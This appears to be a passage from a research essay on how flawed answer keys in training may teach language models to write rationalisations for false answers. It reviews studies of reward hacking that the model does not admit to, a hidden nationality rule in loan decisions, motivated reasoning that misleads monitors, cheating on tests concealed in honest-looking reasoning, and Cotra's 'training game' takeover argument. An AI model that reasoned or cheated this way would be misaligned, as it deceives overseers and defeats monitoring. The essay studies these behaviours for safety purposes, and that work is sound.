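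What the model then writes may depend on whether it can solve the problem. Claude could derive 24, so its working kept contradicting the memorised 48. The small Qwen model had no answer of its own to the functions problem, and once it had written down a pair, it spent the rest of its response defending it. If that difference holds more generally, models should rationalise wrong keys most often on problems that are too hard for them, where reviewers are also least able to recognise the rationalisations.

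## Training examples whose reasoning was written to fit the key

RLVR can reinforce only the arguments a model writes, so a false answer in the key does little harm if the model never gives it. Other training methods lack this limit. Some show the model the keyed answer and ask for reasoning that reaches it, and others score reasoning by how likely it makes that answer. By design, these methods produce or reward arguments for the keyed answer, even when it is false.

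### Showing the model the answer

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method that many later ones build on. In this method, a model writes worked solutions to questions that come with only their answers.

1. The model attempts every question, writing its reasoning and then an answer.
2. If the answer matches the key, the attempt goes into the training set.
3. If it doesn't, the model sees the question again with the keyed answer marked as correct, and writes reasoning for it.
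4. If this second attempt ends in the keyed answer, it also goes into the training set, but with the hint deleted from the question.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the whole set and repeat the process with the new model.

Suppose the key for the counting problem lists 53. The model subtracts the overlap and answers 47, which doesn't match. It then sees the question with 53 marked as correct. It might write "33 + 20 = 53", or it might explain that 15 is on both lists and so counts twice. Either response passes, because the filter checks only the answer. Once the hint is deleted, the argument looks like the reason for 53, but the model gave that answer because of the hint. Zelikman and colleagues call this use of a hinted answer "rationalization", and when the key is false, it is also a rationalisation in the sense used here.

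A model trained on this example may not learn to rationalise, because the example contains only a question, an argument and an answer that follows from the argument. It may instead learn the mistake of counting overlaps twice whenever a question contains the word "or".

The hint step is also used disproportionately on false entries, because it applies only where the model and the key disagree. In the earlier example of a key with 50 false answers in 1,000, false entries caused 72% of the better model's recorded failures. If the model matched the key every time it tried again with a hint, 72% of the hinted reasoning would support a false answer.

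Hinted examples were a small part of the original experiments, which used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final training set covered 78.2% of the questions with unaided attempts and another 8.5% with hinted ones. The hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, hinted examples made up only 0.5% of the data and made almost no difference.

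One CommonsenseQA question has a doubtful key. Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the options for where he might be include an airport and a train station. The keyed answer is train station, which Zelikman and colleagues call surprising. In runs where some training examples kept their hints, the model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station". It had learned that the hinted answer was always right, so it copied the answer without justifying it. The filter would accept this response too. Even a direct request to justify an answer can therefore produce the kind of contradiction seen in the triangle problem.

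### Keeping only unaided attempts

A simpler version of the method leaves out the hint and keeps only the attempts that match the key. It selects for the same faulty arguments, but more weakly.

In Zelikman and colleagues' notation, unaided reasoning comes from p(r | x), the model's distribution over reasoning *r* given the question *x*. Hinted reasoning comes from p(r | x, y), where *y* is the keyed answer. A model that nearly always answers 47 will rarely reach 53 unaided, but can do so when given 53 as the keyed answer. When it does reach 53 unaided, it will mostly be through its usual mistake, forgetting the overlap. With the hint, it can produce arguments it would otherwise hardly ever write, such as a theory about the word "or".

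Developers can find more matches by making more attempts, but this can worsen the reasoning they train on. Even with correct answer keys, Zelikman and colleagues got more correct answers from incorrect reasoning when they sampled more varied attempts instead of giving hints. On addition problems, the working that the model learned to write gradually became meaningless.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a faulty solution that passed such a filter. The task is to count the ways a student can choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The solution counts some combinations more than once and misses others, but its three cases add up to 9, which is correct. Faulty reasoning matches a correct key only by this kind of coincidence, whereas every solution that matches a wrong key contains an error.

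### How a visible answer changes the reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied reasoning that models write with the answer in view. One of their measures is

trajectory anchoring = average over all tokens of (uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer)

where uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. A high score means that seeing the answer made each next word much easier to predict, so the answer was steering the text as the model wrote it.

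Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made its reasoning depend more on the answer, although the reasoning looked slightly more independent. On a scale from 0 to 100, trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5, while the overlap in wording between reasoning and answer fell from 41.9 to 40.2. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it.

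They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reasoning written this way, without the instruction to hide the answer. Its score on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. The answers came from a strong model and were not deliberately false, so wrong keys did not cause the drop. The training questions came from general chat and included little competition mathematics, which probably explains much of the drop. But when a specially trained model first wrote an abstract plan and then filled in the reasoning, training on the result gave 44.2%. The difference of about 11 points, or three AIME problems, suggests that the style of reasoning also matters. Peng and colleagues describe the style that models pick up from answer-aware reasoning as linear, confident and unexploratory. A model with that style might be less likely to stop and notice that 15 is on both lists.

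### Reasoning that cites what the model cannot see

Sometimes the visible answer leaves explicit traces in the training data. In *Reason or Recite*, Kulkarni (2026) audited a training set of 44,040 questions about 3,670 traffic videos. One model had written a caption and a description of events for each video, and another had turned these into questions, answers and reasoning. A model trained on the set would see only the video and the question.

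Kulkarni searched the reasoning for phrases such as "ground truth" and "the provided description". They appeared in 10.1% of the reasoning for scene descriptions and about 1% of the reasoning overall. These are lower bounds, because the search could find only explicit references and would miss reasoning that presented a fact from the caption as something seen in the video.

Watching a small sample of the videos also revealed false labels, including the answers to a set of questions about a collision that never happened. All the questions for a video came from the same description of events, so one invented event could produce several false answers that agreed with each other.

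Kulkarni then had a model rewrite the reasoning for every question. The model saw the video, the original reasoning and the keyed answer, and had to cite evidence with timestamps. The new reasoning had to reach the keyed answer, even where that answer was known to be wrong, but could not repeat it word for word. Depending on the task, the reasoning averaged 109 to 244 words before the rewrite and 429 to 505 after. On several tasks, its overlap with the wording of the answer fell by about half.

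For the collision that never happened, the rewriting model had to either describe evidence of a collision or contradict the required answer. Kulkarni did not check which it did, and notes that nothing guarantees the cited observations are correct. Still, this real training pipeline gave entries known to be false new and more detailed arguments, and removed the references to hidden sources.

For questions with a fixed answer, training on the rewritten reasoning worked better than training on answers alone. Accuracy rose from 94.3% to 100% on 70 multiple-choice questions and from 95.7% to 97.1% on 140 yes-or-no questions. The same automatic process had labelled these test questions, so a model could also gain marks by reproducing that process's errors.

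### Rewarding reasoning that makes the keyed answer likely

In many subjects a correct answer can take many forms, which makes a reliable checker hard to build. Several methods work without one. The model writes its reasoning, the training program appends the answer from the key, and the reward depends on the probability the model assigns to that answer given the reasoning.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree:

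reward = P(keyed answer | question, reasoning)

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, so that one unexpected word does not ruin the score. They also subtract the score that the answer gets with no reasoning at all:

reward = average token probability with reasoning − average token probability without it

with negative results set to zero. *GeneralThinker* (2026) includes a reward based on the logarithm of the answer's probability.

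Suppose again that the key lists 53, and that the model gives 53 a probability of 10% with no reasoning. This probability and the others below are invented, and the example treats 53 as a single token.

| Reasoning | Probability of 53 | VeriFree reward | RLPR reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 33 and 20, then subtracts 6 | 2% | 0.02 | 0 | −3.91 |
| Lists 33 and 20 without mentioning the overlap | 70% | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
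| Argues that 15 should count twice | 95% | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The correct reasoning receives the lowest reward under every method. The explicit defence of double-counting receives more than the simple oversight because it makes the model less likely to do the subtraction when it answers. A checker would reward both equally whenever they ended in 53, but the oversight would end there less often. Zhou and colleagues show that the VeriFree reward equals the average reward from an exact-match checker when only one answer string counts as correct. Ordinary RLVR therefore also favours the defence slightly in this example, but the effect depends on which answers the model happens to sample, whereas VeriFree applies it to every piece of reasoning. Both methods reward reasoning for making the model more likely to answer 53.

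The logarithm makes a larger difference when the keyed answer is very unlikely. Raising its probability from 0.01% to 0.1% barely changes the VeriFree reward, but raises the log reward by 2.3, as much as going from 10% to 100%. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model learns nothing from VeriFree if it starts with almost no chance of reaching the reference answer. When the key is false, this weakness protects the model. A log reward removes that protection, so the false answers that most need an invented argument could start to affect training.

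Some of these methods also train the answer directly. Zhou and colleagues describe a model whose reasoning ends with 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. Two earlier methods would still train the model at full strength to write 6 after that reasoning, which Zhou and colleagues suspect teaches it to contradict its own working. Their method, VeriFree, weights this training by the probability the model gives the reference answer. If the key wrongly lists 53, and the model has correctly derived 47 and gives 53 a probability of 2%, VeriFree would train it to write 53 at 2% of the strength the earlier methods use. Training at full strength would probably make the model memorise the answer without an argument for it.

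These rewards reduce errors by the checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, the RLPR reward agreed with human judgements on general questions better than a rule-based checker, scoring about 0.90 against 0.61 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. But the reward measures support for the reference answer, so it doesn't help when that answer is false. The effect of a false key on the arguments is inferred from the formulas, since the main experiments with VeriFree and RLPR measure accuracy after training on ordinary keys.

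### A teacher that has read the solution

On-policy self-distillation uses the answer to train the model at every token of its response. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reports that more than two hundred works now study the method. One copy of the model, the student, writes a response from the question alone. Another copy, the teacher, is given the question and a reference solution, and predicts each next token in the student's response. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

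If the reference solution ends in 53, the teacher might give "− 6" a lower probability after "33 + 20", and the student would learn to write it less often. Training could then change the argument itself. *VISTA* (2026) reports cases in which the teacher favoured "reference solution said" as an opening, although the student had no reference solution, which is the same fault as in the traffic videos.

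However, the measured effect of a wrong solution is small. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) compared the teacher's signals on 500 problems and found them equally strong for correct and incorrect solutions. Replacing only the final answer of a correct solution barely changed the update. A small difference could still add up over many rounds of training.

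*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) reports training Qwen3-8B with either the correct solutions or solutions to other problems. The model's average score on four maths benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.5% with the correct solutions and to 67.6% with the mismatched ones. The student ran with its thinking mode switched off, and its predictions moved towards those of the same model with thinking switched on. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from recovering an ability the model already had, as in the experiments with random rewards. A method can look robust to wrong solutions because the model learns little from any of the solutions, right or wrong.

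### Learning from solutions that end in wrong answers

Chandra and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on wrong solutions harms a model, since fine-tuning trains it to copy its examples directly. They had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, write 64 solutions to each training problem. They built one training set from solutions with correct final answers and another from solutions with wrong ones, and compared both with human-written solutions where those existed. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B.

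| Test | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong answers | Model solutions, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP (programming) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | None available | 16% | 36% |

These are the highest scores that each model reached on the test at any point in training, so they overstate how well every model did. Even so, the small model scored higher when trained on solutions with wrong answers than when trained on correct human solutions.

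Chandra and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that text by a related model is closer to what the small model would write, so it is easier to learn from. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, the score on MATH-500 rose from 17% to 20%. The second is that much of the work in the wrong solutions was sound. In a sample of ten by Gemma, six had only minor errors, while four of ten solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. The small model was learning how to set out a problem and work through most of it, and an error in the last line did little to interfere with that.

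The benefit shrank and then disappeared as more of the solutions contained bad reasoning. The researchers had the larger model write solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that had correct answers. The model being trained scored 12% on MATH-500 before any training. After training, it scored 18% when a quarter of the solutions had bad reasoning, 14% when half did, 12% when three-quarters did and 8% when all did.

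Other results are mixed. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all of about 1,000 reasoning traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 43.3% when trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers. Filtering removed more than half the traces, including many long attempts at hard problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wrong answers. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B did significantly worse on reading comprehension after training only on traces with incorrect answers.

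*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) paired correct answers with deliberately incorrect reasoning. Models trained on these pairs gave the most accurate final answers in one of its experiments, but their reasoning steps were less accurate than those of models trained on correct reasoning. A model can evidently learn an answer separately from the reasoning that precedes it, so accurate answers are weak evidence of what kind of reasoning it has learned to write.

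None of these experiments used a wrong key to select the reasoning. The wrong solutions in *Shape of Thought* contain whatever mistakes the larger model made, and many are nearly right. An argument written to reach a particular false answer could also be sound except for one step, like "33 + 20 = 53". But if no small mistake leads to the keyed answer, a model asked to justify that answer may have to invent a rule, and its solution would be more like the ones with false lemmas.

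There also appears to be no published experiment comparing a model fine-tuned on false answers alone with a copy fine-tuned on the same answers plus arguments for them. On the counting problem, the first model might only memorise 53, while the second would also practise a method of reaching it and might apply that method to new counting problems.

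## Whether reinforcement learning teaches models to justify the rewarded answer

Reinforcement learning gives a model no arguments to copy, so premise 3 depends on whether the model invents its own. No published experiment seems to have tested this in a model trained with RLVR on wrong answer keys. The evidence comes from experiments that reward something else, such as following a biased rule, and examine what the model writes.

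Rahman and colleagues came closest, but their score for how well reasoning supports an answer can't distinguish a fluent rationalisation from honest work. Their instructions to the judge allowed minor algebra slips if the derivation "still clearly targets that answer". On the triangle problem, a model that changed −½ to −¼ could therefore have earned full marks.

Models may also rarely produce rationalisations. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a failed attempt to generate them as training data. The researchers asked a model for confident derivations of arbitrary wrong answers, but only 3% of the results were usable, because the model kept solving the problems correctly. Another method kept about 80% of its samples, but in those the model reasoned correctly and then switched to the suggested answer without saying so. If a model rarely invents a false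 derivation even on request, RLVR will seldom have one to reward. The 3% figure would probably be higher for an answer like 53, which a model can reach by an ordinary mistake.

### Rewarding false answers that follow a cue

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on questions with a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A. The cue indicated which incorrect answer would earn a high reward. This setup is the nearest published equivalent of an answer key with systematic errors, because the rewarded answers are false and follow a pattern.

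In an article for Scale AI, Siegel and Turpin report that the trained model writes reasoning that "rationalizes why A is correct" and does not acknowledge following the cue. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel (2025) reports that the model acknowledged this 11% of the time, compared with 94% for a model that was first trained to acknowledge such cues.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can reward arguments for false answers. However, as in other hint tests, the question suggests the false answer. Models follow such hints even without this training, so the rewards may have strengthened an existing tendency.

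*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) found that models trained on three tasks, including multiple-choice questions with hints, were less consistently silent about exploiting the reward. Models that often exploited it mentioned doing so inconsistently, and usually only in passing. The researchers also tried GEPA, a method that improves a model's written instructions without changing the model. Instructions that led to frequent cheating often described the trick in detail. GEPA can change only the instructions, so any trick it teaches has to be written there, whereas training that changes the model's parameters can leave the trick unstated.

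### The loan experiment

A professor's opinion strongly encourages the model to defend an answer. *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), a preliminary write-up by Andy Arditi and colleagues, used a less suggestive pattern. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct played a loan officer who had to write an analysis of each application and then approve or reject it. The applications gave age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. Under the answer key, the correct decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American, but the instructions mentioned only the applicant's likelihood of repaying.

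The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, mostly where it summarised the application, and had appeared almost as often before training.

The researchers then compared two applications that differed only in nationality. Each came from a 65-year-old man who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. For the Canadian, the model called this deficit a minor concern and stressed his stable job and the small size of the loan. For the American, it treated the same deficit as a sign of financial strain and added that he might soon retire.

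This looks like rationalisation, but the argument also partly determined the recommendation. The researchers took 1,200 responses that never mentioned nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the original reasoning and had the model recommend again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Nationality had therefore acted mainly by changing the argument, which then led to the recommendation, so this is a borderline case, like the "nudged reasoning" that Macar and colleagues found.

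The researchers also tried rules based on other attributes, and the model learned nearly all of them. It rarely named the deciding attribute, except when the rule was to approve applicants whose income exceeded their expenses, which is an acceptable reason for a loan officer to give.

The study used one model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality. A loan decision also leaves more room for argument than the counting problem. The application doesn't establish whether the man will repay, so a model can make a plausible case either way by changing the emphasis. To do the same in the counting problem, where 15 appears on two lists, it would have to invent a rule.

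### Arguing around a principle

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested what happens when a written principle contradicts a preference the model has learned. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. One rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, and the other four rewarded it for recommending the safe option, the risky option, an immediate payoff or a larger delayed one. In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as examples of what to do and what to avoid.

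They then gave the model principles that favoured the opposite behaviour and tested it on about 60 new prompts per setting. As training progressed, the model followed the principles less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the model's reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated, meaning it argued towards a conclusion the model already favoured), and the ratings rose steadily across all five settings. In one response, the model argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism.

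The reasoning also misled a small monitor, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct. When shown the reasoning, it increasingly approved responses that it had correctly flagged from the answer alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made this mistake much less often, on zero to two of about 60 responses.

The researchers ran each experiment once. One of them rated 50 responses by hand and came within one point of Gemini's rating on 46. Both judged only the text, and an honest misreading of a principle can look like a motivated one. The prompts for the four choice settings asked the model to state which answer it thought was correct before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to defend that answer. When the researchers replaced this request with an instruction to follow the principles strictly, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

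The principles were absent during training, so the rewards never reinforced an argument for evading them. Training taught the model to prefer certain answers, and the strained arguments appeared later, when a principle conflicted with those answers. A wrong answer key could have the same delayed effect. A model might learn to answer 53 by simply adding "33 + 20", then invent a theory about the word "or" only when a user asks about the overlap.

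In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, which conflicted with that rule. After 120 steps of this training, it answered such requests about as often as a copy that had never learned the rules.

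The two differed much more in how they reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with rule training argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The copy without rule training did so before 34% of its harmful answers. It often gave no justification and treated the request as a standard optimisation problem.

So a model may rationalise more when it has learned a rule that the rewarded answer breaks. But the rule for subtracting an overlap has no debatable limits like those of "serious harm", so a model with a firm grasp of counting may not argue harder for 53. On the triangle problem, Claude knew the algebra and simply contradicted itself. Wrong keys may therefore produce more rationalisation in law, medicine or ethics than in arithmetic, though these experiments did not compare subjects.

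### Text that survives without doing any work

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* offers a simpler explanation for these results than a model looking for reasons to give an answer it already favours. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever appears in successful attempts, including text that did nothing to produce the answer. Such text can persist, like a vestigial organ that no longer has a function.

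*EP-GRPO* (2026) measured how indiscriminate this reinforcement is, even with correct answer keys. A model trained with GRPO answered 500 maths problems, and another model judged each step without seeing the outcome. In correctly answered problems, 6.6% of the steps were wrong but still received positive advantages. In incorrectly answered problems, 51.5% of the steps were right but received negative advantages.

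Across many attempts, a remark becomes more common if attempts that contain it tend to earn more than the rest:

average advantage of attempts with the remark = (their success rate − overall success rate) ÷ standard deviation of rewards

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the counting problem and the key lists 53. Four attempts include the remark that "or" covers both lists, and three of those end in 53, compared with only one of the other 12. The overall success rate is 25%, so attempts with the remark have an average advantage of (0.75 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.15, while the others average −0.38. The calculation is the same whether the remark caused the model to answer 53 or the model was already going to give that answer when it wrote the remark.

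Once every attempt ends in 53, all the advantages are zero, so training no longer reinforces the remark but doesn't remove it either. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes learning as a race between reasoning that the model writes down and computation that it does internally. If the internal computation becomes reliable first, the model has no incentive to start writing down the real reason.

One of the loan rules shows how this could produce excuses. The key marked approval as correct only for applicants who spent more than they earned. This reverses sensible lending, so it is the closest of these rules to a wrong key. An untrained model is unlikely to argue that someone deserves a loan because they are in deficit. It is more likely to approve them after calling the deficit small or dwelling on their master's degree. Those attempts earn the reward, so training reinforces the excuses without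 the model having set out to deceive anyone.

To test whether the reasoning in the nationality experiment was vestigial, Arditi made the trained model give its recommendation immediately. It followed the nationality rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation, compared with 99.5% when it could reason first. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* takes this to mean that the model could usually follow the rule without reasoning first, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

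That is a generous reading. Guessing would match the rule about half the time, so removing the reasoning eliminated between 37% and 52% of the model's advantage over guessing. In the earlier test, 85% of recommendations still followed the original reasoning after the nationality changed, which also suggests that the text mattered. Nationality seems to have influenced the recommendation both directly and through the argument, and the model usually followed the argument when the two conflicted. A favourable argument would then help the model earn the reward, so it would not be vestigial.

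Other studies support the account better. Yu and colleagues found that reasoning often lost its influence on the answer even when the rewards were correct. *RFEval* (2026) compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models that differed in their later training, and found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. It uses the term "reasoning shells" for the result of training that rewards an accurate answer even if the text before it is incoherent.

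In a comment on *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, one reader objected that a penalty for long responses would probably remove useless text. The author agreed, but warned that the penalty might also encourage a model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words.

A vestigial argument can still be a rationalisation. If the model reached 53 internally and then presented an argument it hadn't used as its reason, the response meets all three conditions, however training produced that argument. The argument's origin matters more for predicting what the model will do next. A leftover remark about the word "or" should appear mainly on problems like the ones where training reinforced it, whereas a general habit of defending whatever earns rewards could appear anywhere.

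### A penalty for drifting from the original model

Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model's writing close to what it produced before reinforcement learning, partly to keep it readable. Golechha, Black and Bloom found in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that this penalty can also hide cheating.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on difficult programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. For example, a program could pass by ending before the tests ran. The instructions described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, but most learned to use them anyway. Without the penalty, a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo tended to discuss the cheating in its reasoning. With the penalty, it more often wrote as though it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated.

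A simplified version of the training score suggests why:

score = reward − β × ln(probability of the text now ÷ its original probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model would openly plan to cheat once in 1,000 attempts but write honest-looking reasoning in half of them. These frequencies are invented, but β was 0.02 in the experiment. A trained model that always planned openly would lose 0.02 × ln 1,000 = 0.14, while one that always wrote honest-looking reasoning would lose only 0.01. Passing the tests earned 4 points, so cheating pays either way, but honest-looking reasoning makes it slightly cheaper.

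In another set of runs, the researchers first trained models on documents about the loopholes. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo cheated without mentioning it in these runs even though the penalty was apparently off, so the penalty isn't the only cause.

A model that does honest-looking work and then cheats is closer to one that works towards 47 and then writes 53 than to one that argues for a false answer, although the mismatch may be harder to spot in a long program. On a wrong key, the penalty would probably favour text that the original model already wrote often, such as "33 + 20 = 53" or the correct derivation with the wrong answer attached. It would penalise an elaborate theory about "or" more heavily, as well as an open admission that the key usually ignores overlaps.

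### Vaguer reasons for verdicts

Rewarding only the answer can make a model's reasons worse even when no one has planted a false rule. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which evaluate other models' responses during training. Their model listed reasons before choosing the better of two responses. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding choices that matched human experts' preferences, regardless of the reasons.

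The share of the models' reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% before training to 61.97% afterwards. The models replaced specific evidence, such as the location of an error, with general statements such as "the code has a logical error". The share of human experts' reasons that the models identified fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on a separate set of creative-writing examples.

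Wang and colleagues suggest that the model often chose a winner first and then praised it. That would be rationalisation, but their measurements don't show which came first. The vestigial account also fits, since checking the evidence takes effort and may earn little extra reward. In a second run, they also rewarded reasons that matched the experts', and one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. Rewards for the verdicts were nearly the same in both runs, so a model can learn to give the expected verdict with very different reasons.

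Vague reasons would be especially useful to a model trained on a flawed answer key. "Response B is more detailed" can accompany a verdict for B whether or not B is better, while a reason that identifies a real error in B is much harder to reconcile with a false verdict in its favour. Training on wrong verdicts might therefore favour reasons that commit the model to very little, but Wang and colleagues did not test deliberately false verdicts.

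### Isolated errors and patterned errors

Most of these experiments reward something that recurs across many problems, which makes them better models of systematic errors than of isolated ones.

| Setting | What earned the reward | Closest equivalent in a flawed key | What the reasoning did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turpin and colleagues | The false answer that a cue indicated | False answers that share a recognisable feature | Argued for the false answer, usually without admitting to the cue |
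| *Do models say what they learn?* | Approving Canadians and rejecting Americans | A source with a consistent bias | Gave the same facts different weight |
| Howe and Carroll | One kind of choice throughout training | A source with a consistent bias | Bent contrary principles when they appeared later |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Answering harmful requests written as maths | A bias that applies to one style of question | Argued that the model's own rules did not apply |
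| Golechha and colleagues | Passing tests, even by cheating | Tests with the same loophole in every task | Often looked honest when there was a penalty for drifting |

An isolated error should usually lead the model to memorise the answer, as the triangle problem suggests. Random errors should do the same, since no single argument fits them all. A memorised answer doesn't need a justification, so the vestigial account predicts that the model will keep its usual working and end with the false answer.

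Training may still put some pressure on the model to rationalise an isolated error. While the model only weakly remembers the key's answer of 53, correctly deriving 47 will tend to make it answer 47, so arguing for 53 could make the reward more likely. But this pressure applies separately to each wrong entry, and it ends once the model reliably gives the memorised answer.

If the answer key fails to subtract the overlap in every counting problem, the same defence of double-counting always earns the reward. So does adding the groups with no justification, which is shorter and more familiar. Systematic errors therefore make both rationalisations and learned mistakes more likely to spread. Rationalisation has the advantage mainly when the model would otherwise notice the mistake and correct it.

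An ordinary flawed key also differs in its proportion of bad entries, because it mixes a few false answers with many true ones. Howe and Carroll rewarded the biased choice on every training example, and the loan key followed its rule without exception. Howe and Carroll ask whether a model would still learn the same behaviour if only 5% of the data were bad, or would just ignore the bad examples. Even a systematic error in an ordinary key could therefore affect reasoning much less than these experiments suggest, unless the model can recognise the problems where the error occurs.

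## Whether models learn to predict the key instead of the truth

A model that can recognise where an answer key is wrong could give the true answer to most problems and the key's false answer where it expects an error. The argument that training leads to this behaviour has three steps.

1. Some errors in the key follow a pattern.
2. On such a key, a model that predicts the key can earn more reward than one that always gives the truth.
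3. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward.

Audits of real keys support the first step, and the second is arithmetic. Suppose a key covers 1,000 problems, 200 of which ask for a count with an overlap. A careless author who never subtracts the overlap wrote the answers to 50 of these. A careful author answered the other 150 correctly, and the remaining 800 answers in the key are also correct. The table shows the maximum number of keyed answers that a model able to solve every problem could match.

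| What the model does | The 1,000 training problems | 1,000 new problems from the same authors |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the truth | 950 | 950 |
| Forgets the overlap everywhere | 850 | 850 |
| Memorises the 50 false entries | 1,000 | 950 |
| Predicts the key | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the 50 errors were random typing mistakes, a model could match the key on all 1,000 training problems only by memorising the errors, and it would match the key on 950 of the new problems.

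The third step is less secure. Rewards come only from the training problems, where memorising entries scores as well as predicting them. Predicting may be quicker to learn, because all 50 entries reinforce one rule, while memorising requires learning each entry separately. But a model can also follow that rule without any notion of a key. "When a question is laid out like this, just add the two counts" also scores the full 1,000. If the careless author had written all 200 counting problems, a model that always ignored the overlap would match every entry, so an ordinary learned mistake would score as well as prediction.

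### Saying what a person would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a similar choice in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), with a thought experiment about a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault and predicts what its camera will record. A second component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

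Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out about the diamond, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

The two reporters score equally well as long as the people who label the training cases are right. If those people make predictable mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats them. An answer key with patterned errors has the same effect. Answer keys are an easier case in one respect, because anyone can recount the multiples of 15, whereas *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is mainly about facts that people may be unable to check.

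Cotra (2022) applied the worry to training as a whole in *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*. She imagines a model called Alex, trained on many kinds of task by people who rate its work. Raters have biases and make mistakes, so honest work sometimes scores lower than work that exploits them. Cotra argues that if Alex understands how its training works, it will get the highest ratings by "playing the training game", which means working out what will be rated highly and doing that. Alex would then be honest only when it expected honesty to improve its rating.

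Alex can flatter or mislead its raters. A checker that compares two numbers leaves less room for this, so a model that can't tamper with the checker has to earn its reward by guessing which number the key lists.

### Why honesty might win anyway

Honesty may be easier to learn than predicting the key. A model that has worked out 47 only has to write it down, while one that predicts the key must also recognise the author, recall the author's habit and work out what answer that habit would produce. Christiano, Cotra and Xu doubted that simplicity would protect honesty in general, because translating an advanced system's knowledge into human terms might be harder than imitating a person's beliefs. That objection has little force for a counting problem. A better objection is that language models have already had a great deal of practice at predicting authors, since they are first trained to predict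 how texts continue, and texts contain mistakes.

Another objection is that rare errors exert little pressure. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for how a trait spreads when the reward does not explicitly target it. It is a version of the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and s

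where *s* measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. A trait spreads if the responses that show it tend to be the ones that become more likely. Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a suggested answer in the prompt. Only correct answers earned a reward, and the suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The formula closely tracked changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. The keys in this experiment were correct, so it supports the formula and says nothing directly about wrong keys.

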